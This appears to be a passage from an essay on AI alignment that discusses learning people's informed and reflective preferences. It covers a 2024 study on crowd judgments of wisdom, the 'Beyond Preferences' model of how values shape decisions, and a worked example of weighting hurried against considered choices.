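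Researchers can also ask people which changes in values are improvements. In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried this with 500 Americans. Participants discussed with a chatbot what they would want an AI to consider when answering a difficult request, such as one for advice about abortion. They then read stories about people who had changed how they approached such a request, and voted on whether those people had become wiser. About nine in ten participants thought the resulting map of values was fair, even if their own value had not ranked highest.

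This gets closer to people's reflective values than asking them which of two answers they like, but the votes still record the judgments about wisdom that people actually make. In Pennsylvania in 1838, many voters might have said that a man who came to support black suffrage had become more foolish. We could ask how people would vote after more reflection, but then we would have to choose a way of reflecting. Wei Dai thinks finding the right one would take a philosophical breakthrough, with a solution so convincing that everyone ended up agreeing with it.

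In some cases, however, data could make the choice unnecessary. The patient might accept the operation once she knows she will be able to walk, whether she is calm or upset, and whether she hears it from a doctor or a friend. If every serious account of "better informed" leads to the same answer, doctors can act on it without deciding which account is correct. Experiments can show how often this happens for the improvements researchers can produce.

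### Learning reasons as well as preferences

A system may predict informed preferences better if it learns why people have the preferences they do. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. A preference only ranks one option above another. Concepts such as health, helpfulness and beauty contain much more information about what a person cares about and how they might respond to something new.

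They describe decisions as having three stages. A person *evaluates* her options by several separate standards, *commensurates* the results by weighing them against each other where she can, and then *decides*. The second stage may leave some options unranked. Their example is someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. Ordinary utility functions always rank two options or treat them as tied, so they can't represent someone for whom neither country is better and the two are not equally good.

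If a system has recorded only that the patient refused the operation, it has little basis for predicting what she would do with better information. If it has also learned that she values her independence and mistakenly thinks the operation would confine her to a wheelchair, it can correct that belief, keep her values fixed, and predict that she would accept. This method is less reliable when new information would change her values. For example, she might care less about being able to walk after meeting people who use wheelchairs and enjoy their lives.

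Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend models that treat many human errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. Such models can give more weight to decisions people have thought about longer. In the usual choice formula, we could set $\beta$, the measure of reliability, to 0.5 for a hurried decision and 2 for a considered one. Suppose the patient refuses on the spot but accepts after a week's thought, with no new information. We start with even odds on whether the operation is 1 unit better or 1 unit worse by her own standards. The refusal multiplies the odds on "worse" by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, and the acceptance multiplies the odds on "better" by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. The probability that the operation is better by her standards is then about 82%.

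The two decisions would have cancelled out if they had the same $\beta$, so the 82% comes entirely from trusting the second more. Trusting it more is usually sensible, but a person can also spend a week talking herself into something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think their approach may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with a preference for simple explanations. If it does, that is because it also assumes that people are roughly reasonable, which they present as part of its "normative appeal".

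"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" suggests that language models could supply approximate meanings for concepts such as helpfulness, within a more structured model of how people decide. So far this is mainly a research programme. The paper concludes more broadly that AI systems should follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on, rather than aim to satisfy preferences at all. Under such standards, a medical assistant might have to explain the risks clearly and respect the patient's answer, which it could do without knowing what she would want if she knew everything. If she were unconscious, it would still have to estimate her informed wishes. The people who negotiate the standards may also be as poorly informed as the patient.
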